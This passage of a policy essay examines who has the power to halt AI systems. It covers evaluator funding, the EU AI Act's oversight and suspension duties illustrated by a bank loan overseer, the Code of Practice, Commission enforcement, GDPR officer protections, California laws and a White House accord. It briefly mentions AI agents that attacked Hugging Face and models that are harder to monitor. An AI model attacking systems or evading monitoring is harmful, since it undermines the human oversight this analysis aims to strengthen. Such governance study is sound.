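Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that no contributor should provide more than 20 per cent of the money for their independent body. Under the same cap here, the two largest companies would each pay $20 million instead of $35 million, and the others would make up the difference. The last column assumes that the others share it in proportion to their revenue, up to the same cap.

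| Company | Revenue | Payment at 0.05 per cent | Payment with a 20 per cent cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the two largest | $70 billion | $35 million | $20 million |
| The middle one | $30 billion | $15 million | $20 million |
| Each of the three smallest | $10 billion | $5 million | $13.3 million |

With the cap, the smallest companies pay nearly five times as large a share of their revenue as the largest. In return, the fund would lose 20 per cent of its income instead of 35 per cent if one of the largest companies left. That protection is worth having under a voluntary contract. If the law made the levy compulsory, no company could leave, and a flat rate would be fairer.

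If half the money went on staff at $500,000 each and the rest on computing and offices, the fund would employ 100 evaluators, or about 17 for each company, nearly three times as many as METR's team at Anthropic.

A halt could easily cost more than all of this. Suppose an evaluator could delay a new model that was due to bring in a tenth of the revenue of one of the largest companies. Each week of delay would cost that company about $135 million in sales, more than the fund spends in a year. The fund would protect the evaluator's pay, but the company would have a strong financial incentive to find somebody who could overrule her.

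## AI law: who must be able to intervene

A company can't opt out of a law the way it can end a contract with an outside evaluator. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires that people be able to stop certain AI systems, although this requirement doesn't apply yet. In the United States, state laws and a voluntary agreement with the White House mostly concern checking and reporting.

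### A stop button and someone to press it

The requirement covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess creditworthiness or help the police. Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that supplies it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it.

Under the current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. For a loan system, a safe state might mean that new applications wait for a member of staff.

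The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to appoint overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the supplier and the authorities.

The deployer needs only a reason to think there may be a risk, a much lower threshold than the direct proof that regulators thought they needed at Davis-Besse. However, the duty to suspend belongs to the organisation, so somebody inside it still has to decide that the threshold has been reached.

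### The bank's overseer

Suppose a bank's AI system decides 2,000 loan applications a day, and the bank assigns an experienced loan officer to oversee it. She notices that the system is refusing almost everyone from two districts. The cause may be a fault in the data, or the applicants may be worse risks.

She could reverse the refusals one at a time. But if she spends five minutes on each application, she can examine only 96 in an eight-hour day, which is fewer than one in twenty. She could also stop the system while somebody investigates. The bank's staff can process 200 applications a day by hand, so 1,800 people would have to wait. If a third of them went to another bank, and the bank lost €100 in expected profit on each, the halt would cost €60,000 a day.

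The system must have a way to be stopped, and the bank must have given her the "necessary" authority. It is unclear whether that authority must cover stopping the system for everyone or only correcting individual decisions. Article 26 preserves the bank's freedom to organise its own resources, so the bank can make her report to the head of consumer lending, whose targets become harder to meet if she stops the system. He could tell her to keep it running while he decides whether the risk is real.

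Her budget is just as uncertain. "Necessary support" could mean a team of analysts or an hour a week away from her other work.

As an overseer, she gets no special protection from dismissal under the Act. If she reports a breach of the Act, the EU's whistleblower directive protects her, and an employer who then punishes her has to prove it had another reason. But the directive may not help if her manager moves her to another job because she keeps interrupting loans, since stopping a system isn't the same as reporting a breach.

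A special clause in the AI Act treats a bank as having met its duty to monitor the AI system if it follows the governance rules in EU financial law. Those rules are stricter than the Act in one useful respect, because a bank can't remove its head of risk management without the approval of the board members who supervise its executives. A bank could therefore protect the overseer by having her report to the head of risk, but the Act doesn't require this. The duty to suspend a dangerous system presumably remains, because the clause refers only to monitoring, but a bank's lawyers might argue otherwise, since both duties appear in the same paragraph.

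Leaving employers some freedom makes sense because the same article covers both a large bank and a ten-person company that uses software to sort job applications, and the small company can't be expected to create an independent oversight department. But the law could set different requirements for each, much as EU device law relaxes its rules on compliance officers for small manufacturers.

The Commission could still settle some of this without new legislation. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the Act, provides for guidelines on Article 26 that could explain what "authority" means. Certain deployers, including banks that assess people's credit, must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it, and describe their oversight measures and internal governance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026)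 reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. The Commission could add a question about whom the overseer reports to and who can overrule her, which banks could answer at almost no cost.

The Act sets much stricter rules for the police. Officers who use facial recognition to search recorded footage for a particular suspect need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours, except when first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts. If authorisation is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data. A judge can therefore halt the search, and doesn't depend on the police for pay or promotion.

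### A deadline that moved by sixteen months

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (3 December 2026) gives the same dates.

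The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed and won't move automatically if the standards are late again. However, the rules won't cover a system already in use on the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. A bank that installs its credit system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the oversight duties for years. It would have reason to describe each update as minor, and courts could have to decide whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

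One part of the amendments has applied in the EU since 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A ban doesn't depend on an employee having the courage to intervene, but legislators can only ban uses they have already recognised as harmful.

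### The Code of Practice for the largest models

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025. Companies can use a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, to show that they comply. The Code is voluntary, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

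Its Safety and Security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, is more specific about independence than Article 26. It divides responsibility for severe risks into four jobs:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages the risks.
- The executives in charge of research and products own the risks their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them.
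- An internal or external auditor tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

Under this model, the executive who monitors the risks must not also be responsible for research or product development. Companies may choose another arrangement, but those that follow the model are presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. Jared Kaplan is both Anthropic's chief science officer and its safety officer, so he probably couldn't be the monitoring executive, though Anthropic could give that job to someone else.

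The chapter also expects the company's leaders to make sure the people doing these jobs have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Safety staff should have enough independence to assess risks without bias, and the company must not retaliate against workers who give the authorities well-founded information about severe risks.

Signatories to the Code promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. A company must therefore halt if it judges them unacceptable, but the chapter doesn't give the monitoring executive or the auditor the power to make it halt. The Code also doesn't specify whose judgment prevails if the risk officer considers a risk unacceptable and the chief executive disagrees.

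### When the Commission can step in

The European Commission has a power to halt. It can ask a developer for information, evaluate the model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. On 11 September 2026 its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that "in extreme cases" it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

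For a company with annual revenue of $70 billion, the maximum fine would be $2.1 billion, about what it would lose from a fifteen-week delay to the new model imagined in the previous section. Ignoring the Commission could therefore cost more than obeying it. The Digital Omnibus also provides for daily penalties when companies defy certain orders about AI systems built on their own models. At the maximum of 5 per cent of average daily turnover, this company would pay about $9.6 million a day.

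The Commission depends on AI companies for much of its information, though not for its income. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Some covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed since. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament call on the Commission to use its full powers where necessary and argue that it needs more capacity to verify developers' claims about matters such as test results and computing.

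Such a process can work for a model that will be on sale for a year, but it is far too slow for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. Those agents also ran on models that OpenAI hadn't released. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. But restricting, withdrawing and recalling are ways of taking a product off the market, so it is less clear how the Commission would stop a model that a company uses only internally.

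### Data protection officers are harder to dismiss

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on personal data and checks whether they follow the law. Article 38 gives this officer several protections that the AI Act doesn't give to overseers of high-risk systems.

| | Data protection officer | Overseer of a high-risk AI system |
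| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | The employer may not give any about how to perform the tasks | No rule |
| Resources | Whatever the tasks require | "Necessary support" |
| Dismissal | Forbidden as a response to performing the tasks | No special protection |
| Reporting line | Directly to the highest level of management | The employer decides |
| Power to halt | None | The system must allow a stop, but the employer decides who may use it |

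An employer can avoid the ban on dismissal by giving another reason. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, who also led its legal team, saying it was restructuring and would outsource the work. German law allows a company to dismiss such an officer only for a serious cause, and the German courts held that this restructuring wasn't one. Leistritz argued that the German rule went further than the GDPR permitted.

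The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the employer in *Leistritz v LH* in June 2022. It held that countries may protect data protection officers even from dismissals unrelated to their work, provided that an employer can still remove one who is no longer qualified or doesn't do the job properly. Germany's rule against such dismissals is much more useful to an officer than the GDPR's own ban on dismissing her for doing her job, because she doesn't have to prove her employer's motive. An overseer at a bank, or an engineer who approves aircraft for Boeing, would benefit from the same rule.

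Even the best-protected data protection officer can only advise, but she can contact the national data protection authority about problems she sees from inside the organisation, and the authority can order the organisation to stop processing the data. AI law could copy this arrangement by giving overseers a protected route to a regulator. That route would still be slow, so the overseer would also need permission to stop the system while she waits for a reply.

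### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. The law does not give anyone the power to halt a model. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $70 billion takes in that amount in about eight minutes.

The law's protection for whistleblowers is probably more valuable. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general, the federal authorities or certain people within the company about a breach of the law, or about a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If an employee shows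 that such a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly pass the reports on to their officers and directors.

These conditions may exclude some reasonable warnings. For example, a court might decide that the letter from three OpenAI researchers about harder-to-monitor models expressed a general worry about the future, and so didn't describe a specific and substantial danger.

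California's SB 813 began as a proposal for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and a certificate would have helped developers defend themselves in court. Unlike most makers of medical devices in Europe, who need a certificate before they can sell a device, a developer could have released a model even if a certifier had refused to certify it.

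AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also accept reports of misconduct by them. This could make it harder for careless auditors to keep finding clients, but it wouldn't give auditors the power to halt an AI-driven action. Illinois's SB 315 is also an audit law and creates a duty to check without a power to halt.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises them as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers:

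| Layer | What it is supposed to do |
| --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from breaking into other systems |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and make sure the company fixes any problems |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls and monitoring work as intended |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the team and the auditor, and make sure the company fixes the problems they find |

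The accord creates duties to check for problems and fix them. It doesn't expressly authorise a board committee to hold up a release, though a determined committee could treat its job of ensuring that problems are fixed as a reason to do so. OpenAI's committee already has a stronger power, so the accord could make more difference at Anthropic, whose safety policy gives the board's risk committee no role.

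The outside auditor's position is particularly weak. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them. Her company sells AI audits, so stricter standards might bring it business, but she is right about the gap. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the companies under audit will help decide what a good audit is.

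Trump described the accord's approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it, although their reputations may suffer if others notice. On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force, which will coordinate federal policy and is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities after 120 days, in early February 2027.
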